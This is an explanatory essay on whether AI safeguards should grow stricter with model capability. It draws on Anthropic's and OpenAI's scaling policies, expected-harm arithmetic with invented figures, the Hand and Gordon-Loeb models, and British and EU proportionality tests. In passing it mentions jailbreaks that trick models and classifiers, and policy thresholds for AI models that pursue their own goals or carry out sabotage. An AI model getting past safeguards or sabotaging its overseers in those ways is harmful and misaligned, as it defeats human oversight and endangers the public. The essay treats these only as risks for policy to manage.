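# Should AI safeguards become stricter as models become more capable? The proportionality argument and its critics

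## The idea that protections should rise with a model's dangerous capability

Many AI developers and people who write AI policy hold that protections against the theft and misuse of an AI model should become stricter as the model grows more able to contribute to severe harm. Biological weapons are the usual example. A model that cannot help anyone make one needs little protection against that misuse, since even a criminal with full control of it would be no closer to a weapon. If a model could guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through the work, its developer would need strong protections to stop people from getting that help and to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this principle "proportional protection".

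### Capabilities, weights and safeguards

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or to break into well-defended computer systems. Capability is separate from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. A model may be able to write an attack program and still refuse every request for one. The most important aspect of a capability is usually its uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success at the harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. A model that only repeats what is in a library book gives almost none. Developers estimate capability and uplift with tests, but these show a model's full ability only if testers draw it out with good prompts, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. Researchers call this elicitation, and weak elicitation makes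 a model look safer than it is.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model on their own or rented computers, without the developer's safeguards.

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe. Deployment safeguards protect against harm from a model's use. A typical one is a classifier, a separate AI model that reads the user's input and the main model's answer as it appears, and can stop a dangerous exchange partway. Security safeguards protect against theft or unauthorised modification of the model. Under the security plans Anthropic drew up in October 2024, which its page of policy updates still shows (Anthropic, 2026), no employee has standing access to a model's weights. A colleague has to approve each request, access is temporary, and fake copies of the weights sit on the network as bait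 for intruders.

Deployment safeguards and security for the model's weights each do little without the other. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers, which stay on the developer's servers, so strict deployment safeguards do not restrain anyone who steals a badly guarded model. Strong security does not stop a user from getting the same help through the ordinary chat window with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model or its classifiers into letting a forbidden answer through. The risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place is called the residual risk.

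### From biosafety levels to High and Critical

The idea of graded protection came from laboratories that handle germs. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and set how tightly a laboratory should contain its work, depending on the organism and the procedure. In September 2023 Anthropic borrowed the scheme for the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Its "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, started at ASL-1, for systems such as a chess program, and rose from there. The policy's general framework came from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models.

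The first version of Anthropic's policy had fairly mechanical triggers. For the danger that a model might act on its own, the trigger was passing at least half of a set of test tasks. Anthropic also set a safety buffer so that stricter safeguards would apply before a model reached the dangerous level. The buffer was a factor of six in effective compute (the computing power spent on training, adjusted for better algorithms). A year later the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that margin. It dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of testing could not yet support a precise one.

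Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, named the common form of such policies in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Part of the attraction is that people can accept the same commitment without agreeing about the future. Someone who thinks AI will never be of real help with a weapon can sign alongside someone who expects it next year, because the sceptic does not expect to have to act on the commitment. Both have to trust the test that decides whether a model has the capability.

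Anthropic's October 2024 revision changed that test. A capability threshold is a level of ability, named in advance, at which Anthropic considers its existing safeguards inadequate and requires stricter ones. Under the revised rule, staff had to make the case that a new model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. On paper this is stricter than a pass mark, because uncertainty counts against release. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judged the case, and outsiders could no longer check a score to see whether stricter safeguards should have applied.

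OpenAI adopted a similar structure in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds in each field, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It reaches Critical if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. For example, a model that could help a novice make a known biological agent counts as High, while one that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent counts as Critical. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model also during development.

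Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) argues that safeguards should be proportional to risk so that a developer can apply its strictest measures to the models that pose greater risk, leave more freedom for the rest, and avoid hindering progress unnecessarily. A model able to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons required ASL-3 deployment safeguards against misuse and ASL-3 security against theft by non-state attackers. A model able to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher also required ASL-3 security, but instead of ASL-3 deployment safeguards, the company had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

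Anthropic justified the rule by saying that protection should be proportional to risk, but it tied stricter protection to capability. The justification supports the rule only if capability is a good guide to risk. This condition matters for much of the later dispute.

### Where the rule stands in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July, and the company appears to have published no later version by mid-November. The policy still has a table that matches capability thresholds to mitigations, but the table now separates the mitigations Anthropic plans to carry out itself from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to carry out the industry-wide mitigations alone, because it fears that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the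 pace.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, by use or by theft |
| New chemical or biological weapons: the model can stand in for scarce world-class experts | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses; policy advice on the most worrying pathways | The same argument for well-funded, well-staffed attackers; security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
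| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: the model could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Regular public reports on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research: the model replaces or dramatically speeds up large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security research, logging and AI analysis of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review | A strong argument that covers attackers with the backing of top-tier states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

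RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop attackers at the matching level of a second scale, which runs from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the strongest states (OC5).

Some of the entries are more exact than the summary suggests. For new weapons, Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world, and a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. It measures the model's contribution against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for automated research, which Anthropic currently tests only for research on AI itself, is met if either a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the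 cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part through automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, a ninefold gain, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain.

Between the table's first and second rows, the recommended security rises to a level that should hold against capable states, while Anthropic still firmly commits only to security "at least as strong" as ASL-3.

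The recommendations also no longer set fixed safeguard levels. Anthropic says that listing controls for future models proved too rigid, and it keeps the ASL labels only for protections already in place. A developer should instead make "a strong argument" that it has contained the danger at each threshold, by whatever means. This fits proportionality rather well, since the right measure depends on the threat and on techniques that may not exist yet. But it is harder to check whether an argument is strong than whether a developer has a particular control. The strength of an argument is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic concedes that parties may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. It would like third parties to judge these arguments across the industry. For now its own executives approve its risk reports, and a full outside review is compulsory only when a report covers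 a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed that threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, just under the 2 that the policy requires, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". On 6 November, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

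Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner also reports that only a day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The policy allows this because it counts doublings that Anthropic expects as well as those it observes. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, the company has since said it has activated part of the policy, though it is unclear which part.

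Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI, too, was rewriting its rules, the Preparedness Framework, after its model Astra came near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The new version does not seem to have appeared. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, OpenAI describes checking at each stage, from research through internal use to public release, that the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for the access people have to it. The document also introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. So both companies have kept the rule that protection should rise with capability, and both now rely more on argument to establish how much protection is enough.

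The case for the rule rests on three claims:

- The more a model can contribute to severe harm, the greater the expected harm (the probability of each possible harm times its size, added up) if its developer leaves it unprotected.
- Safeguards cost money, computing power and legitimate uses, so a developer that put the strictest ones on every model would pay mostly for protection against harm that the weaker models could not do.
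- A more dangerous model is a bigger prize, so it draws more determined and better-equipped attackers, and safeguards that were good enough for its predecessor may fail.

Critics answer with three objections:

- Capability is a poor proxy for risk, which also depends on who can use the model, what the model tends to do and how well its possible victims can defend themselves.
- Guarding one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, so protection should depend on what other models already offer.
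- Proportional reasoning leaves the most capable models underprotected, because the tests are least reliable and the possible losses largest exactly where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

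## The argument from expected harm

The claims about harm and about cost join into one argument, which has four premises:

1. The greater a model's dangerous capability, the greater the expected harm if its developer uses no safeguards.
2. Stricter safeguards remove a larger share of that harm.
3. Stricter safeguards cost more.
4. The right strictness is the one at which the cost of the safeguards plus the remaining harm is smallest.

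Proponents conclude from these premises that safeguards should become stricter as dangerous capability rises. This follows only if one further condition holds, which is easier to see in a formula.

### The formula

A developer who accepts premise 4 chooses the strictness s that gives the smallest value of

C(s) + H(c) × r(s)

C(s) is the yearly cost of safeguards of strictness s, including the value of the legitimate uses they impede. Lowercase c is the model's dangerous capability, and H(c) is the expected harm that a model with that capability would add in a year with no safeguards. The term r(s) is the share of this harm that gets through, which is 1 with no safeguards and 0.02 with safeguards that stop 98% of the harm. The residual risk is therefore H(c) × r(s).

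Adding cost to harm requires a common unit, here dollars, so somebody has to put a price on deaths, as transport regulators do when they decide which road improvements are worth the money. H is also an average, so a certain loss of $1 billion every year and a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 billion both give an H of $1 billion, though many people would pay more to avoid the second. The formula leaves out that preference and the possibility that the developer's estimate of H is badly wrong.

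### Three invented models

Suppose models A, B and C would cause expected harm of $10 million, $100 million and $1,000 million a year without safeguards, and their developer has three options for each. All the numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The last three columns show the cost of the safeguards plus the remaining harm.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Cost of safeguards | Share of harm that gets through | Total for model A | Total for model B | Total for model C |
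|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Standard | 30 | 20% | 32 | 50 | 230 |
| Strict | 150 | 2% | 150.2 | 152 | 170 |

The total is smallest for A with no safeguards ($10 million), for B with standard safeguards ($50 million), and for C with strict safeguards ($170 million). Standard safeguards have a lower total than none when 30 + 0.2H is less than H, which means H is above $37.5 million. Strict safeguards have a lower total than standard ones when 150 + 0.02H is less than 30 + 0.2H, which means H is above about $667 million.

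These cut-offs serve as capability thresholds. A developer who cannot recalculate H for every model can estimate in advance how capable a model must be for H to exceed $667 million, and require strict safeguards for models at or above that level.

The rule does not make the three models equally safe. With the cheapest option in each case, $10 million of harm a year remains for Model A and $20 million each for B and C. Model A gets no safeguards because standard ones would cost $30 million and avert only $8 million of harm.

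### When strictness rises with capability

Going from standard to strict safeguards costs an extra $120 million for each of the three models. It averts a further 18% of the harm, which comes to $1.8 million for A, $18 million for B and $180 million for C. The harm averted exceeds the extra cost only for C.

The argument therefore depends on an unstated condition: extra strictness must avert more harm at higher capability, by enough to exceed any rise in its own cost. The formula meets this condition automatically because C and r depend only on s. This assumes that safeguards that stop 98% of the harm from model B would also stop 98% of the harm from model C, and at the same cost. Either assumption could be false.

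Model C is worth more effort to an attacker, so the strict safeguards might let 15% of its harm through instead of 2%. Their total would then be $150 million + $150 million = $300 million, compared with $230 million for the standard safeguards. The strict safeguards would still avert $50 million more harm than the standard ones, but they would cost $120 million more. Their total would be lower only if they let less than 8% of the harm through.

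Strict safeguards may also cost more for model C than for B. C is probably more useful, so a classifier that wrongly blocks one request in a hundred destroys more value. If the strict safeguards cost $300 million, their total is $320 million and the standard safeguards are again the better choice. Strict safeguards are the better choice for C only if they cost no more than $210 million.

In both cases the best strictness stays the same from B to C instead of rising. A still more dangerous model would justify the strict safeguards once H reached about $2,400 million if they let 15% through, or about $1,500 million if they cost $300 million. Strictness should still increase with danger, but changing one input greatly changes the H at which the stricter level should begin.

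### Estimates of harm and of what gets through

Researchers have only begun to estimate the real quantities. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the yearly harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the average harm of a success. They do this for a world with the AI model and for a world without it, and the difference corresponds to H(c).

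A more capable model can raise any of the factors. The evidence is clearest for the probability of success, at least in simulations. According to figures that Anterola and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed a simulated 32-step attack to take over a corporate network in none of ten attempts. Of two models released that April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten in an early evaluation and six of ten in a later one. Real networks have people defending them, so these rates do not carry over directly to criminal attacks.

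In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), a team led by the non-profit SaferAI, estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack with little or no use of AI. They then estimated how the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success would change with AI that reached a given score on two benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised expected damage above the baseline. Damage rose significantly again for an imagined system that could do every task in the benchmarks. Human experts made these estimates for only one scenario. For the rest, the team used language models playing the part of experts, which tended to predict smaller effects than the humans did. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results support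 premise 1 as a tendency, although two scenarios showed no rise with the AI of 2025.

In biology, the best available estimates are forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the expected harm rises from 300 deaths a year to 1,500, and both figures would be higher if the epidemic could kill more people.

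Harm need not grow in proportion to uplift, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up to a mid-2025 laboratory trial, forecasters considered a future trial in which language models made people five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Most had slightly lowered their forecasts after seeing the actual trial's results.

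Estimates of r are scarcer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a method in which testers attack the safeguards and the developer records how long they take to get past them. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that much time, uses this to estimate the remaining harm, and subtracts the harm that would have happened without the AI assistant.

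Anterola and colleagues use a cruder multiplier, set at 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access and sometimes above 1 for open weights. As in the formula above, the same multiplier applies at every level of capability, which they call a simplifying assumption. With illustrative inputs for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public-access level to keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year, which implies roughly $67 billion a year under public access.

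They take the world's yearly damage from cybercrime to be $500 billion, but the estimate they rely on ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying this input alone across that range would move the 1.5% to anywhere between about 0.75% and 7.5%. They present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check and do not claim that any existing restricted-access scheme meets it.

Murray and colleagues object that most developers skip this step. A company that tests for a capability and then applies safeguards has measured neither H nor r, so it cannot know how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. This criticism seems right. The argument from expected harm supports the ascending order of thresholds in existing policies, but without credible estimates of H and r, it cannot show that any particular threshold is in the right place.

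### The Hand formula

Judges weighed the same quantities long before AI. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, had to decide whether a barge's owner shared the blame for its sinking. On 4 January 1944, the *Anna C* and five other barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster had readjusted the ropes. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank. Two tugs at the scene had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the man who looked after it had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

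Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty to take care depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P × L. He added that the danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, so the duty varies with time and place. He also considered the burden on the man on board, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He ruled only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and so had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

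P × L is an expected harm, like H, and B is a cost, like C(s). The storm raises the expected harm, as dangerous capability does in the AI argument, so a precaution that was excessive in calm weather becomes reasonable.

Hand's inequality compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected injury, which is the right comparison only if the precaution prevents the injury entirely and no cheaper one is available. For a hypothetical model with an H of $200 million and the same three options as before, strict safeguards cost $150 million, so a literal reading would make a developer negligent for leaving them out. Yet the cost of safeguards plus the remaining expected harm is $70 million with standard safeguards and $154 million with strict ones. Applying the test to each further step avoids the mistake. Moving from standard to strict safeguards costs another $120 million and averts another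 $36 million of expected harm, so it isn't worth doing.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Economists of computer security arrived at a similar calculation. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. In their notation L is the loss from a breach times the probability that someone attacks. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds no security, z is what the company spends on added security, and S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending. The company should choose the z that makes its net benefit as large as possible:

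[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Since v × L does not change with z, this is the same as minimizing z + S(z, v) × L. This expression has the same form as C(s) + H(c) × r(s), where z is the cost, v × L is the harm without safeguards, and S(z, v) divided by v is the share of that harm that gets through.

At the best level of spending, z*, a tiny change in z leaves the net benefit unchanged. Differentiating with respect to z and setting the result to zero gives −S_z(z*, v) × L − 1 = 0, or

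−S_z(z*, v) × L = 1

Here S_z, which is negative, is the rate at which the probability of a breach changes with spending. The condition means that the last dollar spent on security averts one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before, so spending either less or more than this amount leaves the company worse off. A larger L raises the best amount to spend. If the first dollar averts less than a dollar of loss, the company should spend nothing.

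In one case they work through, L is $400,000, v is 1 and the first $100,000 of security halves the probability of a breach. The best spending is then exactly $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. They went on to show, for two broad families of S, that the best spending is always below 1/e of the expected loss v × L, or about 37%. (The number e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.)

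Baryshnikov and Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, independently extended the result to every S for which successive dollars bring equal or shrinking percentage cuts in the probability of a breach. If R is the expected loss that remains at the best spending z*, the last dollar cuts R by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R. Every earlier dollar cut the loss by at least that fraction, so the loss before any spending was at least R × e^(z*/R). Spending is therefore at most (z*/R) × e^(−z*/R) of the original loss. Since x × e^(−x) is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1/e, spending is never more than 1/e of the original loss.

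The 37% limit does not hold for the invented options, so it cannot show that the developer of model C, with an H of $1,000 million, should never spend more than about $368 million a year on safeguards. For a model with an H of $40 million, standard safeguards cost $30 million, or 75% of the expected harm, and are still the best choice, with a total of $38 million against $40 million for none. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can buy security in small amounts with no fixed cost, but a developer who has paid for half a classifier may have no protection at all.

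The limit also fails under smoother assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* considers threats that a company can remove completely for a finite sum, so later dollars can bring larger percentage cuts in risk than earlier ones. He gives examples that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, yet the best amount to spend is close to 50% of the expected loss. Without one technical condition, on how smoothly S curves, that share can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

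Gordon and Loeb excluded the cases that matter most for AI. They assume that the company cares only about averages, but say that this becomes unrealistic for catastrophic losses and that they did not intend the model for national or public assets. They also count only the company's own losses, whereas most victims of a misused AI model would be strangers to its developer. Their attackers do not react to the defence, either. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) added an attacker who chooses how many attempts to make and gives up when success becomes too unlikely to be worth the cost. The best level of security spending is then generally well above Gordon and Loeb's, and a small change in vulnerability can make it jump sharply.

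The 37% is therefore of little use to an AI developer. Gordon and Loeb's less famous result that the best spending can fall as vulnerability rises bears more directly on proportional safeguards. In one of their two families, the probability of a breach, S(z, v), is v raised to the power αz + 1, where α measures how productive the spending is. Suppose L is still $400,000 and α is 0.00001. If v is 0.37, the first $10,000 lowers the probability of a breach to about 0.335 and averts some $14,000 of expected loss. If v is 0.9, the same $10,000 lowers it only to about 0.891 and averts less than $4,000. With these figures the company should spend nothing when v is below about 0.1, because the information is already fairly safe, or above about 0.7, because protecting it is too expensive. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a plan to sell a business unit, which can leak through so many people that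 watching them all would cost more than it saved.

Lelarge worked out when this reversal cannot happen. If the loss L grows, it is enough that more spending lowers the probability of a breach. If the vulnerability v grows, extra spending must also lower that probability by more when v is higher. His theorem covers separate options as well as continuous spending, so it applies to a choice between no safeguards, standard safeguards and strict ones.

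Rising capability may affect an AI developer in both ways. If a more capable model only makes successful misuse more damaging, the effect is like a larger L, and the best strictness never falls. If it also attracts people who are better at getting past safeguards, the effect is partly like a higher v, and the best strictness can fall. If standard safeguards on the invented model C let through 98% of the harm and strict ones 90%, the totals are $1,010 million and $1,050 million, against $1,000 million for no safeguards. Under the formula, the best choice is then to leave the most dangerous of the three models unprotected.

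Few people would accept that advice, and its most likely flaw is that the list of options is incomplete. A firm cannot easily do without its customer list, but a developer can choose not to release a model, or not to build it. Not building model C would give up all of its benefits and prevent all of its harm. With safeguards this weak, that is the cheapest option unless the model's benefits exceed $1,000 million a year.

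## Different rules for what counts as proportionate

Choosing the option with the smallest total is one meaning of "proportionate", but safety regulators, courts and philosophers also use the word for other rules, which can require different safeguards for the same model. Suppose a fourth invented model, D, would cause $300 million of expected harm a year without safeguards. At the costs and leakage rates of the earlier example, standard safeguards cost $30 million and leave $60 million of harm, while strict ones cost $150 million and leave $6 million.

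### Cost-benefit balance

Under a cost-benefit balance, the developer chooses the option with the smallest sum of cost and remaining harm. For model D, the sums are $300 million with no safeguards, $90 million with standard ones and $156 million with strict ones, so the developer should choose standard safeguards. American presidents have told federal agencies to judge major regulations in roughly this way since 1981.

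Under this rule, a dollar of cost counts the same as a dollar of harm, whoever bears it. If the developer of model D stops at standard safeguards, it and its customers save $120 million, and other people suffer another $54 million of harm. The rule favours stopping there because the saving is larger than the harm, even if nobody compensates the victims.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law gives harm more weight than cost. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had interpreted similar words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after the side of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. It held that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. Pipeline operators still quote the judgment in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate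 ALARP* (2020), where ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act in most workplaces, takes the judgment to mean that a firm must adopt a practicable measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

To apply the test, an inspector divides the cost of the measure by the money value of the harm it averts and compares the result with a "disproportion factor". The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how large the factor should be, and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE had given to a public inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

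HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at HSE's 2003 prices for deaths and injuries. If that value is multiplied by a disproportion factor of 10, the firm might have to spend up to about £93,000.

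For model D, moving from standard to strict safeguards costs $120 million and prevents $54 million of harm, a ratio of 2.2. With a factor of 3, the developer must adopt the strict safeguards. But 3 is the figure for workers, and most victims of a misused AI model would be members of the public. Standard safeguards are enough at a factor of 2, but the developer needs strict ones at 10.

The balance calls for strict safeguards once harm exceeds about $667 million a year. Under gross disproportion, the cut-off is that figure divided by the factor, or about $333 million at a factor of 2, $222 million at 3 and $67 million at 10. HSE also expects the factor to rise with the risk. So a more dangerous model needs stricter safeguards both because they avert more harm and because each dollar of that harm counts for more.

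Under HSE's method, a firm may count only the costs that it bears itself. If $40 million of the extra $120 million fell on users whose requests a classifier wrongly blocked, only $80 million would count. The ratio would fall to about 1.5, and the developer would need strict safeguards even at a factor of 2.

HSE is also wary of close results. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a ratio slightly above the disproportion factor does not convincingly show that the firm can skip the measure. Estimates of harm from AI are at least that uncertain. So even with a disproportion factor of 2, a ratio of 2.2 would not justify skipping the measure for model D unless the developer had used cautious figures throughout.

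### A fixed ceiling on residual risk

Under a fixed ceiling, the developer must keep residual risk below a set level, whatever that costs. If the ceiling is $10 million a year, model D needs strict safeguards, because standard ones leave $60 million. Model C has $1,000 million of unprotected harm, and even strict safeguards leave $20 million, so its developer may not release it. With these safeguards, no model with more than $500 million of unprotected harm can meet the ceiling, however useful it is.

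| Invented figures: harm without safeguards, $ million a year | Balance | Gross disproportion, factor 3 | Gross disproportion, factor 10 | Ceiling of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (model A) | None | None | Standard | None |
| 100 (model B) | Standard | Standard | Strict | Strict |
| 300 (model D) | Standard | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| 1,000 (model C) | Strict | Strict | Strict | No release |

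A ceiling is not always the most demanding rule. Model A already meets it without safeguards, so its developer has no duty to do more, even if a cheap measure would halve the remaining harm.

British nuclear regulation deals with this by combining an upper limit with a test of gross disproportion. After the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and HSE (1992) is the revised version of the resulting document. According to NERA's *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, there is now usually a legal upper limit on radiation exposure and a much lower level that counts as "broadly acceptable". Between the two, a plant's operator must keep reducing risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate. Above the limit, HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a justification.

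### Suitable, necessary and not excessive

Courts use another test when they review measures a government has imposed on a firm or citizen. In European Union law, a measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well, and its burden must not be excessive for what it achieves. In *Fedesa* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice applied this test and upheld a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. It said that where lawmakers have wide discretion, it would strike down only a manifestly inappropriate measure.

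The legal test protects the regulated party by limiting what a government may demand, but it does not oblige the government to demand any safeguards. HSE's test instead sets the minimum that a firm must do.

The answer for model D depends on the regulator's aim. If the aim is to get residual risk below $10 million a year, standard safeguards cannot achieve it, so an order to use strict ones is necessary. If the aim is to get it below $60 million, standard safeguards are enough, so the order fails as unnecessary. Even if the order is necessary, a court would have to decide whether $120 million is excessive for averting $54 million of harm. A court that deferred to lawmakers, as in *Fedesa*, would probably let the order stand.

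### Steel's account of precaution

The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction when a threat is serious. Critics object that it can justify almost any restriction. The philosopher Daniel Steel answers them in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) with an account of what makes a precaution proportionate. He builds each version of the principle from a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. One version might be that people should significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe.

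Steel then sets two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass. A developer can therefore use cost to choose between adequate precautions, but not as a reason to take none.

For model D, the answer depends on what makes up the $300 million. It could be $300 million of fraud every year, or a 0.3% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. Both count the same in the balance, but only the risk of disaster would trigger the version of the principle above. The developer would then have to adopt whatever counts as a significant restriction. If that means stopping 98% of the harm, the developer needs strict safeguards, or a cheaper measure that works as well.

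Steel's consistency test can also count against a safeguard. Suppose strict safeguards on a model that is good at hacking also locked out the people who defend power grids. If this could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, the principle that recommends the safeguards would also forbid them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to pause alone, which is that the least careful developers would then set the pace. But Anthropic claims only that such a pause could leave the world less safe, and the pause would fail Steel's test only if it could plausibly lead to a catastrophe.

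### How other industries adjust their requirements

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that proportionality, meaning fitting requirements to an organisation's level of risk and its ability to carry them out, was one of two principles guiding the design of these regimes. This is meant to avoid undue burdens, so that firms see the rules as legitimate and are more likely to comply.

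The three industries differ in how much cost matters. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires, but may consider it for any protection beyond that. The Department of Homeland Security sorted high-risk chemical plants into four tiers and demanded more of the riskier ones until Congress let the programme lapse in 2023. The federal security rule for patient records requires hospitals and insurers to consider their size and the cost of a measure as well as the risk.

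Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether an operator can afford a safety measure, and it holds all operators to the same standard.

The difference would matter to a start-up that had built model D but earned only $100 million a year, and so could not pay $150 million for strict safeguards. A regulator who took the firm's means into account might accept standard safeguards, but a regulator who followed ONR's approach and required strict ones would expect the firm to keep the model off the market. Allowances seem reasonable for paperwork. Anthropic, for instance, suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary work when deciding who must submit risk analyses. Allowances are much harder to defend for safeguards, because a small developer's model can do as much harm as a large developer's.

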